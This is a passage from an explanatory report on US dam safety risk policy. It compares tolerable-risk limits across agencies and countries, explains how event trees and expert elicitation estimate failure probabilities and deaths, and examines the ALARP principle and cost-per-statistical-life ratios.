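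British officials looked for benchmarks in disasters the country already guarded against. After safety improvements, the industrial plants on Canvey Island in the Thames had about a 1 in 5,000 chance per year of an accident causing more than 1,500 casualties. The designers of the Thames Barrier, which protects London from tidal floods, had to keep the chance of overtopping below 1 in 1,000 per year. From these cases, the Health and Safety Executive inferred that 1 in 1,000 per year was roughly the highest tolerable chance of a major disaster where society had little choice. It said people might reasonably demand a lower chance for nuclear power.

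The dam limits are far stricter. At 1,500 deaths, the Corps' line allows a yearly chance of about 1 in 1.5 million, or one three-hundredth of the Canvey figure. The comparison is rough, since Canvey had several plants and "casualties" may include the injured, but the British benchmarks still do not explain the American line.

Hong Kong's line for hazardous plants matches the Corps' line up to 1,000 deaths, where Hong Kong's has a vertical cutoff that rules out anything larger. In 1994 the Australian National Committee on Large Dams adopted a line for dams that corresponds to an annualized life loss of 0.001, and the US agencies later used the same value. The Bureau of Reclamation justifies its choice mainly by its consistency with other dam safety organizations.

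In its 2011 revision, Reclamation kept the guideline at 0.001 but began applying it to the total from floods, earthquakes and ordinary operation. It had previously compared each category with 0.001 separately, so a dam just under the guideline in all three could have had a total close to 0.003.

### Slopes of -1 and -2

The slope of a limit line on a logarithmic chart shows how quickly the permitted probability falls as the death toll rises. The Corps' F-N limit has a slope of -1, so the permitted probability falls tenfold when deaths rise tenfold. With a slope of -2, which the Netherlands adopted for its chemical industry, it falls a hundredfold. The table compares the two slopes for lines that start at 1 in 1,000 for one death.

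| Deaths | Permitted yearly chance, slope -1 | Permitted yearly chance, slope -2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion |

The Bureau of Reclamation explains the downward slope by society's aversion to large disasters, which the Corps and FERC also cite. But when each point on the chart is a single possible failure, only a slope steeper than -1 gives large disasters extra weight. With a slope of -1, expected deaths are the same all along the line, so one failure that kills 1,000 people counts the same as 1,000 equally unlikely failures that kill one person each.

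In 2022 the Bureau of Reclamation said the line's exact slope and the point where it begins to slope matter less than the idea of holding dams that could cause mass casualties to a higher standard. Many different lines fit that idea. According to *Societal risk criteria*, an article from an industrial safety consultancy, regulators' upper limits around the world differ by a factor of more than 100, and the Dutch limit is so restrictive that its merits are open to question.

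### Why Australia added a floor

In 1994 the Australian committee drew its line so that it leveled off at 1 in a million a year, and in 2003 it raised that floor to 1 in 100,000. The change allowed a dam that could kill 1,000 people to have a failure probability ten times as high as before.

The Bureau of Reclamation quotes the committee's explanation of the floor. The committee called it "without precedent" and described it as the lowest risk that dam owners could realistically assure with the available technology and estimation methods. Many existing dams were built when technology was very poor, and owners could not practicably bring them up to the standard of a good modern dam. The alternative to the floor was to abandon such dams, but the committee thought their benefits justified keeping them.

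This reasoning combines a measurement problem with a judgment about benefits. If engineers cannot reliably estimate probabilities below 1 in 100,000, they cannot show that a dam meets a stricter limit, but that doesn't make the risk more tolerable to the people downstream. The case for the floor therefore depends on the value of the dams. It builds into the limit the kind of trade-off that the US agencies make only in exceptional cases.

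In 2006, New South Wales also had little confidence in estimates below 1 in 100,000, but it chose instead to consider case by case each existing dam whose failure could kill more than 1,000 people. Reclamation based the special region of its 2011 chart on this policy.

### Do people accept the risks they live with?

The British limits are based on *revealed preference*, which means inferring what people value from what they do or put up with. Hartford reports that Rimington's group began by asking what risks the public accepted, "even if unknowingly". The historical failure rate would also be evidence of revealed preference if an agency used it to show what people tolerate.

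In *Acceptable Risk*, the decision scientist Fischhoff (1994) argues that behavior reveals people's values only when they are choosing among alternatives. The best evidence of those values comes from informed, thoughtful and uncoerced choices. People who seem to ignore a risk may not know about it, may misjudge its size, or may have no way to object. This reasoning underlies his warning, which FERC quotes, about building past injustices into a standard.

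The objection is stronger for some of the numbers than for others. A miner is at least paid for taking a risk, and the British regulator made some allowance for imposed risk by dividing the workers' limit by ten. People who live below a dam may have had no say in whether it was built, so we can learn something about engineering from the failure rate of such dams, but very little about the residents' preferences.

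The alternative is *expressed preference*, or asking people. Fischhoff sees difficulties here too, because few people have settled views on how much risk they would accept for a given benefit, and an ordinary survey may record passing opinions as deeply held values. He suggests giving a sample of citizens time and help to work through the question, much as a jury does. Neither Reclamation nor FERC reports doing this to set its limits.

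Fischhoff also rejects the idea of a single acceptable risk for every technology, because people reasonably accept more risk for larger benefits. He proposes that a technology is acceptable only if its benefits outweigh its risks for every member of society. A dam might pass this test for a farmer who irrigates from its reservoir but fail it for a family downstream who gets no benefit, even though both face the same risk. The family would then be owed more safety or compensation.

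This proposal also conflicts with the net-benefit test, which allows gains for many people to outweigh a serious loss for a few. It would be much harder to apply than a fixed limit, because officials would have to estimate the benefits as well as the risks for everyone affected, and decide which attitudes to risk count as reasonable. Fischhoff acknowledges that he left many details unresolved.

### Who has the authority to choose?

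The Health and Safety Executive said that weighing the benefits of nuclear power against its risks was "for Parliament and the public", and that regulators should give them the best available advice. It invited comments on its 1988 document and published them all that November. The Hinkley Point inquiry then examined the document in public.

The American process was less public. Under the 1978 act, the Secretary of the Interior decides which modifications are "reasonably required", and Congress did not specify a tolerable level of risk. Reclamation explained its reasoning in a 1999 paper that it never published and marked the 2011 rationale "For Official Use Only".

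The Corps, Reclamation and FERC held a joint workshop on tolerable risk in March 2008. The Corps' *Exploration of Tolerable Risk Guidelines for the USACE Levee Safety Program* (2011) describes a second workshop, on levees, in 2010. About 60 invited participants came from federal agencies, professional societies, nongovernmental organizations and four other countries.

The Bureau of Reclamation takes no position on what risk society should accept, and it avoids the terms "tolerable risk" and "criteria". It explains that a hard line would be difficult to defend when different teams produce approximate estimates by different methods. That is a good reason for flexibility, but it doesn't settle who may decide how much risk people downstream should bear. Whatever the agency calls its guidelines, they affect those people by influencing which dams it repairs.

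FERC, by contrast, claims to act on society's behalf. It has one advantage over the Corps and Reclamation because it does not own the dams it judges. But it took its numbers from earlier guidelines and has no evidence of its own that they match the risks Americans would tolerate.

In Hartford's view, accepting a remaining risk is a political decision that a dam owner cannot make alone unless it has the political authority. He also says that the numbers date from around the 1980s and that public attitudes have changed dramatically since then. When the Bureau of Reclamation reviewed its values for the 2022 guidelines, it asked whether they still suited its mission and organizational objectives, and kept them.

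## How is the risk of a dam estimated, and how far can the estimate be trusted?

Engineers estimate a dam's annual failure probability and annualized life loss from flood and earthquake records, past failures, laboratory tests and their own judgment, because neither figure can be measured directly. *Best Practices in Dam and Levee Safety Risk Analysis* (2019), a manual shared by the Bureau of Reclamation and the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers, covers hazards from leaking embankments to faulty spillway gates and uses much the same method for all of them. A team describes how the dam could fail, splits the description into events, and estimates the probability of each event and the number of people the flood would kill.

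### Writing a failure mode as a story

The Bureau of Reclamation asks its teams to write each failure mode as a narrative that runs from normal operation to an uncontrolled release. The narrative should name specific places in the dam and include only events that make things worse. It should also use definite statements, such as "erosion begins" instead of "erosion could begin", because the team must judge how likely each one is to be true.

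One of Reclamation's examples starts with water seeping through fractured granite at one end of a dam. When the reservoir reaches a critical level, the water begins to scour soil from where the embankment meets the rock. It carries the soil through the fractures, with no filter to stop it. The embankment soil is fine-grained enough to hold up a roof over the growing cavities, and there is no loose material upstream to wash in and plug them. Eventually the cavities join, and water under reservoir pressure breaks out on the downstream side. Workers fail to stop it, the slope slumps until it undermines the top of the dam, and the reservoir empties.

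The step-by-step account gives the team something to estimate, which a label such as "internal erosion" would not. Engineers can ask whether the builders sealed the fractures, whether the soil would hold a roof over an eroded channel, and how quickly anyone would notice muddy water.

### Turning the story into a probability

Engineers lay out the story as an event tree, a diagram that branches wherever an event may or may not happen. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Event Trees*, a chapter of the shared manual, explains that each probability is conditional. When a team estimates the chance that no filter stops the eroding soil, it must assume that erosion has already started, even if that is very unlikely. The probability of a complete path is the product of all the probabilities along it:

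P(failure) = P(load) × P(event 1, given the load) × P(event 2, given the load and event 1) × …

The load is whatever stresses the dam, such as a high reservoir level or an earthquake. Its probability is expressed per year, so the product is also a yearly figure.

The table applies this to internal erosion at the hypothetical dam introduced with the limits. The events come from the Bureau of Reclamation's *Internal Erosion Risks for Embankments and Foundations* (2019), but the numbers are invented for illustration. The reservoir fills every year, and a flood raises it above its previous record level in one year out of 100.

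| Event | Ordinary year | Year with a record level |
|---|---|---|
| The year is of this kind | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Erosion starts | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| No filter stops the eroding soil | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| The soil holds a roof over the growing hole | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Upstream material neither limits the flow nor plugs the hole | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Workers fail to detect or stop the leak in time | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| The dam breaches | 0.5 | 0.8 |
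| Product of the column | 0.000048 | 0.000012 |

No year can be of both kinds, so the team adds the two products and gets 0.00006, or about 1 in 17,000. Record levels occur in only 1 percent of years but account for a fifth of the risk. The example is realistic in linking record levels to greater risk. Foster's team at the University of New South Wales found that nearly all internal-erosion failures through embankments happened when the reservoir was above its record level or within about a meter of it.

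A real analysis usually has more than two load ranges. Analysts start with a curve that gives the yearly chance of the reservoir reaching each level. If the reservoir has a 0.1 chance of reaching one level and a 0.01 chance of reaching a higher one, the chance that the year's peak falls between them is 0.09. For each range, analysts estimate the chance that the dam fails if the peak falls there, and multiply it by the chance of such a peak. They then add the results. With narrower ranges, the sum comes closer to the exact answer, an integral over all possible levels.

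The Bureau of Reclamation's *Combining and Portraying Risks* (2019) describes a total risk over all failure modes, as well as subtotals for one part of the dam, such as the spillway, or for one range of floods. The subtotals help engineers find the source of most of the risk.

The result can depend heavily on a single judgment. If the chance of erosion starting were three times as high in both columns, the yearly probability of failure from internal erosion alone would be 1.8 in 10,000, above the limit of 1 in 10,000. The Bureau of Reclamation considers the start of erosion arguably the hardest event in the chain to estimate, as well as the most important.

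The way a team divides a failure sequence into steps can also distort the estimate. Suppose it splits an event with a probability of 0.5 into two steps and casually gives each step 0.5. Multiplying them halves the estimate to 0.25, although nothing about the dam has changed. Each step should have had a probability of about 0.7. The Bureau of Reclamation warns its analysts not to let the number of branches determine the risk.

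### Where the probabilities come from

At the Bureau of Reclamation, flood and earthquake specialists use published procedures to estimate the probabilities of different loads on the dam before the risk team meets. A separate group estimates how the dam would respond, and judgment matters most in that step.

No formula covers the whole process of internal erosion. Engineers have a rule of thumb that water rising through sand can start erosion when the hydraulic gradient, the drop in water pressure in feet of water per foot of flow path, is about 1. According to the Bureau of Reclamation, there is no widely accepted equivalent for horizontal flow, and erosion has occurred at far lower gradients. The gradient was 0.06 at A.V. Watkins Dam in Utah and 0.02 at Wister Dam in Oklahoma. Laboratory tests show how a small sample of soil erodes, but a real seepage path winds through soils that vary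 from place to place and has few instruments along it.

Estimates can also start from past incidents. Foster and colleagues derived rates for the start of erosion from dam incidents worldwide, and Reclamation derived its own from incidents at its dams. These rates may already combine several events in the chain. For example, an incident may have been noticed only because erosion had started and no filter had stopped it. A team that uses the incident rate for the start of erosion and then multiplies it by the chance of a missing filter counts the filter twice, so its estimate will be too low.

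To estimate each response, the team starts with such a rate or with a neutral probability of 0.5. It then lists the evidence that makes the event more or less likely and adjusts the probability to match. For instance, coarse gravel beside the dam's core would raise the probability that eroding soil can escape, but tests showing that the gravel could trap the soil would lower it. This structured questioning is called *expert elicitation*.

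A facilitator checks that the estimators understand the question and that their answers fit the evidence. The Bureau of Reclamation lets facilitators challenge unreasonable numbers and expects them to stop the analysis if the team keeps misreading the evidence. Facilitators generally center the result on the majority's estimates and give outliers less weight. This limits the effect of one person's careless guess, but it would also give less weight to an engineer who is the first to recognize an unfamiliar danger.

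Critics have argued that the process relies too much on "inherently fallible" engineering judgment, a phrase the Bureau of Reclamation quotes from the forensic report on California's Oroville Dam. Others warn that cognitive biases can skew the numbers. Reclamation replies that its experts judge simple physical events rather than abstract statistical parameters, and that the results don't have to be precise to guide spending. This argument is reasonable when a dam's estimated risk is far from the guideline, but weaker when the estimate is close to it or when several judgments are wrong in the same direction.

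### Estimating how many people would die

For most of its dams, the Bureau of Reclamation divides the flooded area into parts and assigns each one a fatality rate. The rate depends mainly on how severe the flood is and how much warning people would have. Suppose 100 people live just below the example dam and have little warning, so 4 percent of them die. Another 1,000 live farther away and have hours to leave, so the rate there is 0.1 percent. The estimate is four deaths in the first group and one in the second, for a total of five, which is the number assumed earlier for internal erosion at this dam.

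The fatality rates come from about 60 floods over 100 years for which there was enough information to establish the severity and warning time. None of them involved the rapid flooding of a very large city, so the evidence is thinnest for the disasters that would kill the most people.

Reclamation sometimes uses simulation in such cases. The Corps' program, LifeSim, models how a warning spreads, how people decide to leave and how they move along the roads as the water advances. An analyst can use it to see whether a traffic jam would trap people or how many lives an earlier warning would save. The results still depend on assumptions about when officials would issue the warning and how residents would react.

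Some people outside Reclamation consider its simpler method suitable only for initial screening. The agency argues that evacuation planners need to know where people could get stuck, but someone deciding whether to repair a dam mainly needs to know roughly how many people could die. It tells analysts to use reasonable best estimates with wide ranges instead of deliberately pessimistic assumptions. This makes comparisons between dams fairer, but the best estimate then has no built-in safety margin.

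### Ranges and averages

Engineers usually give a range along with each best estimate. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws a random value from each range, calculates the dam's risk, and repeats this many times. The result is a spread of possible risks, which analysts can summarize by its mean.

A small chance that the risk is very high can dominate that mean. Suppose nine out of ten runs give a failure probability of 1 in 100,000, but the tenth gives 1 in 1,000. The mean is about 1 in 9,000, which is above the limit, although most runs are far below it. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Dam Safety Public Protection Guidelines* (2011) compare the mean with the guideline values but advise decision-makers to notice when the mean and the median are far apart. In this example, the best next step might be to investigate why the tenth run differs from the others.

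The Bureau of Reclamation used to calculate the risk range for a whole dam by adding up the low estimates for all its failure modes, then doing the same for the high ones. This was mathematically unsound, because every failure mode is unlikely to be at the high end of its range at once. Some engineers also treated the resulting ranges as objective science and hesitated to change them even when they disagreed. Teams now choose the range themselves, so it is another expert judgment, not a statistical confidence interval.

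### Uncertainty, confidence and the dam safety case

The Bureau of Reclamation distinguishes uncertainty, the range of values a probability could reasonably take, from confidence, which concerns whether new information could change the estimate enough to matter.

The team could have high confidence in its conclusion about a dam even when the risk estimate is very uncertain. If the guideline is 1 in 10,000, every value in a range from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100,000 leads to the same conclusion. A range from 1 in 12,000 to 1 in 8,000 is much narrower but straddles the guideline, so one more soil test could change the conclusion. Reclamation doesn't regard low confidence of this kind as a fault in the analysis.

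The team combines all this in the dam safety case, a written argument that can override the estimate. The case covers the conventional engineering evidence, the probabilities, and the team's confidence in the result. The Bureau of Reclamation expects the evidence to support the risk estimate, "not the other way around". If the calculated risk is high but the dam has good filters and decades of seepage records showing no problems, the team has to explain the conflict or reconsider its numbers.

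The agency also wants the dam safety case to be definitive rather than balanced, because the technical team proposes a decision, which an advisory team reviews before senior officials choose whether to accept it. This gives officials a clear recommendation, but a document written to persuade them is unlikely to include the strongest objections. The case can correct a bad calculation, but many of the same people produce both, and both rely on the same kind of judgment.

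### Comparing the estimates with past failures

In the summer of 1997, Reclamation paid a student to check its early risk analyses. *Comparison of Failure Modes From Risk Assessment and Historical Data* (Tatalovich, 1998) compares the teams' average estimates for 16 dams with the historical failure rates that Von Thun had compiled. The table gives both as failures per million dam-years.

| Cause of failure | Historical rate | Average estimate | Number of estimates | Estimate compared with history |
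|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtopping | 157 | 47 | 16 | 3 times lower |
| Piping (internal erosion) | 95 | 32 | 20 | 3 times lower |
| Structural failure | 35 | 97 | 9 | 3 times higher |
| Foundation failure | 19 | 1,340 | 17 | 71 times higher |
| Spillway failure | 9 | 68 | 12 | 8 times higher |
| Earthquake | 7 | 185 | 42 | 27 times higher |
| Sliding | 7 | 0.6 | 5 | 11 times lower |

By this measure, the teams' estimates were too low for the two most common causes of failure and far too high for foundations and earthquakes. The largest gaps are well beyond the factor of two or three that Reclamation considers harmless.

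A few extreme estimates explain much of the difference. Tatalovich reports that without them, the averages were relatively close to the historical rates. For example, a single estimate of 0.02 among the 17 for foundations would account for almost 90 percent of their average. This is reassuring about the typical estimate, but agencies decide on repairs one dam at a time, so an extreme estimate could still lead to a wrong decision about that dam.

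The historical rates are also an imperfect standard. They cover many dams unlike Reclamation's, and the agency may have chosen to analyze dams that already worried it. Major earthquakes are so rare that the record may contain too few. If the earthquake rate comes from the 297,000 dam-years of western records that Tatalovich lists, it is based on about two failures. An estimate well above that rate could be right.

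Reclamation also wanted to know whether different teams produced consistent results. The failure modes and probabilities varied widely, but some or all of that variation could come from differences between the dams rather than the teams. A direct test would have several teams analyze the same dam without seeing one another's work.

In several cases, the Bureau of Reclamation found that a risk estimate high enough to call for "expedited" action came down significantly after closer study. Some of these reductions would be expected even if the initial estimates were right on average, because engineers re-examine the highest estimates, many of which are too high by chance. Estimates that are too low by chance get less attention, so errors in the more dangerous direction are harder to find.

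The Bureau of Reclamation acknowledges these weaknesses. Its 2011 guidelines describe risk estimates as "little more than index values", and its *Building the Case* adds that they are neither accurate nor precise. Its *Preface* (2019) to the shared manual treats the numbers as less important than identifying and understanding the main sources of risk. An index can still be useful for comparing dams, but only if teams produce it consistently, and Reclamation concedes that complete consistency is not possible.

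### Failure modes that nobody considered

If analysts leave out a way the dam could fail, their estimate omits that risk, and the uncertainty ranges around their other numbers won't reveal the omission. Tatalovich found a possible example among earth dams 100 to 300 feet high and built after 1960. Structural failures had occurred at a rate of 6 per 10,000 dam-years in this group, yet none of the analyses he gathered for such dams included a structural failure. There may have been good reasons to leave it out in each case, but the omission deserved an explanation.

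The Teton failure shows how experienced engineers can overlook a danger. Tests before construction had shown that the fractured rock would need a great deal of grout, a cement mixture that seals cracks. To reduce the amount, the designers had the worst of the rock dug out and the trenches filled with compacted soil. This put erodible soil directly against open fractures. The Bureau of Reclamation says it didn't immediately recognize the danger because the trenches, though new, resembled a kind it had often built. It says that today it would check such a change for ways it could make the dam fail. That makes an oversight less likely, but someone must still notice that a familiar-looking design is different.

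A risk analysis that counts only breaches can miss serious failures like the one at Oroville. In February 2017, water tore apart the concrete chute of the dam's main spillway and then eroded the hillside below its emergency spillway. The dam did not breach, but officials evacuated more than 180,000 people, and reconstruction cost over $1 billion. Under Reclamation's traditional method, a failure mode had to end with a breach of the structures holding back the reservoir, so a team could have described the destruction of a spillway perfectly and still have excluded it from the estimate.

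After Oroville, the Bureau of Reclamation began to study "incomplete failure modes", which cause serious damage or public disruption without a breach and are unlikely to kill people directly. It rates their probability and economic cost on a four-by-four grid but sets no numerical limit for them. Different teams will probably identify different threats at the same dam, which Reclamation welcomes because successive reviews should then cover more possibilities.

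Analysts also leave some human errors out of ordinary estimates. Unless they are studying a failure mode that involves such an error, they assume that operators open the spillway gates at the prescribed water level, that staff read the instruments on schedule, and that the top of the dam is as high as the drawings show. If an owner is careless, the actual risk may be higher than calculated.

### Why estimates near one in a million are unreliable

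The Bureau of Reclamation once applied its life-loss guideline even to extremely unlikely failures. A dam whose failure could kill 10,000 people needed an estimated failure probability below 1 in 10 million a year. Engineers put great effort into calculating such small probabilities, but the results were still highly uncertain. Reclamation concluded that predictions become unreliable for yearly probabilities below about 1 in a million.

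The risk is hard to estimate partly because records of floods and earthquakes are short. If a river gauge has 100 years of data, analysts who want to estimate the flood with a 1 in a million chance of occurring each year have to extrapolate to a period 10,000 times as long as the record. They usually stop at some maximum load and assume that anything larger adds little risk. The Bureau of Reclamation warns that this assumption can be wrong and tells engineers to examine it when a failure could do great harm.

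Small errors also build up when a team multiplies many probabilities. The example chain has six judgments after the load. If each is too low by a factor of 1.5, the final estimate is too low by a factor of about 11.

For a dam that looks very safe, the chance that the analysis is wrong can matter more than the calculated risk. If 100 dams each have an estimated failure probability of 1 in 10 million, but an unrecognized flaw raises one dam's true probability to 1 in 10,000, the average for the group is about 1 in a million, roughly ten times the estimate. More detailed work on the known failure modes would not reduce the risk from unrecognized flaws.

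An agency also cannot check very low estimates against its own record of failures. If it had 300 reservoirs, each with a 1 in a million chance of failing per year, it would expect about one failure every 3,300 years. If the true risk were ten times higher, it would still expect only about one every 330 years. Reclamation's guideline for dams that could kill more than 1,000 people is 1 in a million per year, so its estimates are hardest to check for the dams whose failure would kill the most people.

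## What does "as low as reasonably practicable" require once a dam is under the limit?

Once a dam is under the tolerable risk limit, a high enough cost can justify not reducing the risk further. The principle of "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) determines how high that cost must be, and the usual test comes from an English case about a coal mine.

### Edwards v National Coal Board

In 1947 a collapsing wall killed a miner at a colliery in South Wales. His widow sued the National Coal Board, which ran Britain's mines, and the case reached the Court of Appeal in 1949. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to secure the roof and sides of every "travelling road", a passage miners use to get to and from work. According to CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a summary by a British legal-advice charity, this duty was absolute, and an owner who breached it could escape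 liability only by proving that preventing the breach had not been "reasonably practicable".

In *Edwards v National Coal Board*, Lord Justice Asquith said that "reasonably practicable" required the owner to weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner could omit a measure only by showing a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice.

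This test favors safety in two ways. An owner must take a measure even if it costs somewhat more than it seems to be worth, because only a grossly disproportionate cost is a defense. The owner also has the burden of proof, so if the evidence about the risk or the cost is inconclusive, the owner loses. Asquith did not say how large a disproportion had to be to count as gross, and his test doesn't require anyone to put a price on a life.

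Most duties in Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 extend only to what is reasonably practicable. According to *Reasonably practicable*, a book chapter on the phrase, older cases still influence how people understand it. The Health and Safety Executive built the idea into its three-region framework, and dam safety took it from there. The word "gross" in the disproportion test may have less legal support than its wide use suggests. In *Edwards vs National Coal Board 1949*, a thread on a forum for British safety professionals, one contributor reports that the House of Lords dropped "grossly" in a similar mining case, Marshall v Gotham, in 1954. A forum post is weak authority on the law, and the Health and Safety Executive's guidance still required the disproportion to be gross.

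### ALARP in American law

FERC describes ALARP as one of two principles about risk in US common law, or judge-made law. The other is strict liability, which makes a dam's owner pay for the harm it does, however careful the owner was. Strict liability also began in an English case, Fletcher v. Rylands, after a reservoir failed and flooded a neighboring mine. In 1866 Judge Blackburn held that anyone who collects on his land something likely to do harm if it escapes must "keep it in at his peril". Most US states have adopted the concept of strict liability.

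An owner who has made a dam as safe as is reasonably practicable has a good defense against a charge of carelessness, but strict liability applies even to owners who were careful. FERC says that courts "may" use ALARP to judge whether an owner has met its duty to the public, but it cites no American case in which a court did so.

The Bureau of Reclamation is more cautious. It considers the relationship between ALARP and tort law, which governs claims against the federal government, "not well established" in the United States. It also sees no universal agreement on what ALARP means or how to apply it. Each agency has therefore written its own definition.

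The legal uncertainty matters most to the non-federal owners that FERC regulates. In FERC's *Comment Disposition Summary Table* (2020), a reviewer with experience at the two federal dam agencies feared that FERC would get "bogged down" in cost-per-life calculations and pointed out that agencies had made many risk-informed decisions without them. FERC replied that public and private owners face "a much stricter liability" than the federal government, so ALARP matters more when these owners argue that a risk is tolerable. But even if FERC agrees that a risk is tolerable, its agreement gives the owner no legal protection.

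### Calculating the cost to save a statistical life

The calculations that worried the reviewer start with the cost to save a statistical life. The US Army Corps of Engineers defines it as follows, with every quantity a yearly average:

Cost to save a statistical life = (cost of the measure − economic losses averted − savings in operation and maintenance) ÷ expected deaths prevented

The economic losses include flooded property and the water, power or navigation that the dam would no longer provide. If the measure averts more in losses than it costs, the numerator is negative and the Corps counts the result as zero. Dividing the result by the value of a statistical life gives the disproportionality ratio.

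The Corps uses the value of a statistical life that the Department of Transportation currently publishes. The department's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), on a page effective March 2026, gives $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. The figure was $13.7 million for 2024 and $9.1 million for 2012, and it rises with prices and real incomes. Other agencies may use different values. FERC notes that the Office of Management and Budget's 2003 circular suggested a range from $1 million to $10 million.

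Suppose a dam has an annualized life loss of 0.0002 deaths a year, a fifth of the limit. A warning system would cost $500,000 and halve the deaths from any failure, preventing an average of 0.0001 deaths a year. At an interest rate of 3 percent, $500,000 is equivalent to $15,000 a year. If the system averts no economic losses, the cost to save a statistical life is $15,000 divided by 0.0001, or $150 million, about 10.6 times the current value of a statistical life.

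### How large a ratio is too large?

The Health and Safety Executive developed a sliding scale for gross disproportion. The greater the risk, the less weight the owner may give to cost, so the higher the ratio must be before the disproportion counts as gross. The Australian National Committee on Large Dams based its 2003 ratings on this scale. FERC reproduces the ratings, using a value of about $10 million per statistical life to convert the committee's dollar figures into ratios.

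| Case for taking the measure | Ratio when the risk is just below the limit | Ratio when the risk is near the bottom of the range |
|---|---|---|
| Very strong | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.2 |
| Strong | 1 to 2 | 0.3 to 1 |
| Moderate | 2 to 10 | 1 to 3 |
| Poor | 10 or more | 3 or more |

The bottom of the range is a hundredth of the limit. FERC's version has gaps between 0.5 and 1 and between 0.2 and 0.3, and it gives no rule for rating a risk between the two columns. If the cutoff for a poor case fell steadily on a logarithmic scale of risk, from 10 at the limit to 3 at the bottom of the range, it would be about 7.5 for a dam at a fifth of the limit. The case for the warning system is therefore poor, though not by a wide margin.

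Other reasonable assumptions could change the result.

| Change to the example | Cost to save a statistical life | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | $150 million | 10.6 |
| Interest rate of 2 percent | $100 million | 7.0 |
| Interest rate of 7 percent | $350 million | 25 |
| System lasts only 20 years | $336 million | 24 |
| True risk is three times the estimate | $50 million | 3.5 |
| True risk is a third of the estimate | $450 million | 32 |

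The ratio is too low because the original $15,000 covers only interest on the purchase price, as if the system lasted forever and cost nothing to run. But a threefold error in the risk estimate, which Reclamation considers normal, could bring the ratio down to 3.5 and make the case moderate. A ratio close to the cutoff is therefore not enough to decide whether to buy the system.

The ratings also imply a ceiling on what an owner should spend to save lives once a dam is under the limit. The limit allows at most 0.001 deaths a year, so even a perfect repair could prevent no more than that. At a ratio of 10, preventing those deaths would justify spending $142,000 a year, or a lump sum of about $4.7 million, discounted at 3 percent. At a ratio of 1, the lump sum would be only about $470,000. These sums would pay for alarms, instruments and small repairs, but rarely for a major reconstruction.

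Economic losses can raise that ceiling. Suppose the dam in the example has a 1 in 20,000 yearly chance of failing, and a failure would do $2 billion in damage. A filter that halved the chance of failure would prevent the same 0.0001 deaths a year as the warning system, and would also avert $50,000 a year in expected damage. If the filter cost $1.5 million, or $45,000 a year, it would cost three times as much as the warning system, but the damage averted would exceed its cost. Its cost to save a statistical life would therefore be zero, and the case for it would be very strong.

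### The Corps: four factors

When the US Army Corps of Engineers judges whether a risk is ALARP, it considers how far the risk is below the limit, how cost-effective further reduction would be, whether the dam complies with the Corps' essential engineering guidelines, and what concerns the community raises in public meetings.

The Corps considers the case for further risk reduction stronger when the cost to save a statistical life is below the value of a statistical life, and weaker when it is equal or higher. The dividing line is a ratio of 1, as in an ordinary cost-benefit test. Gross disproportion is not one of the Corps' four factors, and the Corps tells its staff to keep reducing risk until further action is "impracticable or not cost effective". The warning system, with a ratio of 10.6, would do badly on this factor. Strong local demand for it could still change the decision, because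 the Corps does not specify how to weight the factors.

### FERC: a recommended ratio but no pass mark

FERC (2020) says in its chapter on risk analysis that no mathematical formula can determine whether a risk is ALARP. The chapter also defines ALARP inconsistently. It first says that an owner may stop when the next reduction is not cost-effective, then says that the cost must be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. A measure that costs three times its benefit could fail to be cost-effective without coming close to gross disproportion, so the owner could refuse it under the first definition but have to carry it out under the second.

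FERC does not require a particular ratio, but it "strongly recommends" that owners calculate one for each option. The owner then decides what ratio is appropriate, taking legal advice if necessary, and documents the reasons. FERC gives the most weight to cost-effectiveness, the level of risk and disproportionality. It also considers good practice, public concern, and practical matters such as whether a repair would create new and poorly understood risks. It will not consider whether the owner can afford the work, except perhaps by allowing more time.

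Following good practice can replace much of the calculation. FERC normally accepts full compliance with its engineering guidelines as proof of adequate long-term safety. It also generally accepts a higher risk than full compliance would achieve, if the owner can reliably show that the dam meets all the risk guidelines.

FERC says that where public concern is high, the risk would normally have to be at most a hundredth of the limit. Its examples of what can raise concern include a possible death toll above 100, a nursing home or prison immediately downstream, and a community that has lost trust in the owner after an earlier incident. For such a dam, ALARP acts almost as a second limit, at an annualized life loss of 0.00001. Even with the warning system, which is a poor investment according to the ratings, the example dam would be at 0.0001, ten times too high. FERC doesn't resolve this conflict,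 and it admits that little guidance or precedent exists for taking public concern into account.

### Reclamation: a second look

The Bureau of Reclamation applies ALARP after a team has written its dam safety case. The case concentrates on the main sources of risk, and the team then looks for other worthwhile measures that the case did not justify. The team can now do this wherever the dam falls on the risk chart, and the obligation to recommend action grows with the potential death toll.

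Reclamation considers an action practicable if it adds value, has an "intuitively high benefit to cost ratio" or is "low-hanging fruit". It does not ask teams to calculate a ratio. It rules out grossly disproportionate measures, such as rebuilding a whole spillway to lower the yearly chance of failure from 2 in 10 million to 1 in 10 million. Because teams may differ about what is practicable, Reclamation says they should discuss recommendations for such actions with its Dam Safety Office before making them formally.

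By the same reasoning, engineers modifying a dam should consider adding practicable defensive features even if these would not measurably reduce the risk. Reclamation takes the same approach to temporary safety measures, to risks during construction, and to incidents that cause serious disruption without a breach.

Reclamation calls ALARP "an opportunity" to do more and says that teams "can" recommend such actions. This wording is useful because it lets engineers propose extra safety work, but it is a much weaker commitment than the 1911 Act, which required a mine owner to take every reasonably practicable measure or answer for it in court.

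### A weighted cost-benefit test or a different duty?

Once an analyst has calculated a ratio, ALARP looks like a cost-benefit test with extra weight on safety. Both tests then have the same form:

Net yearly cost of the measure < k × value of a statistical life × expected deaths prevented per year

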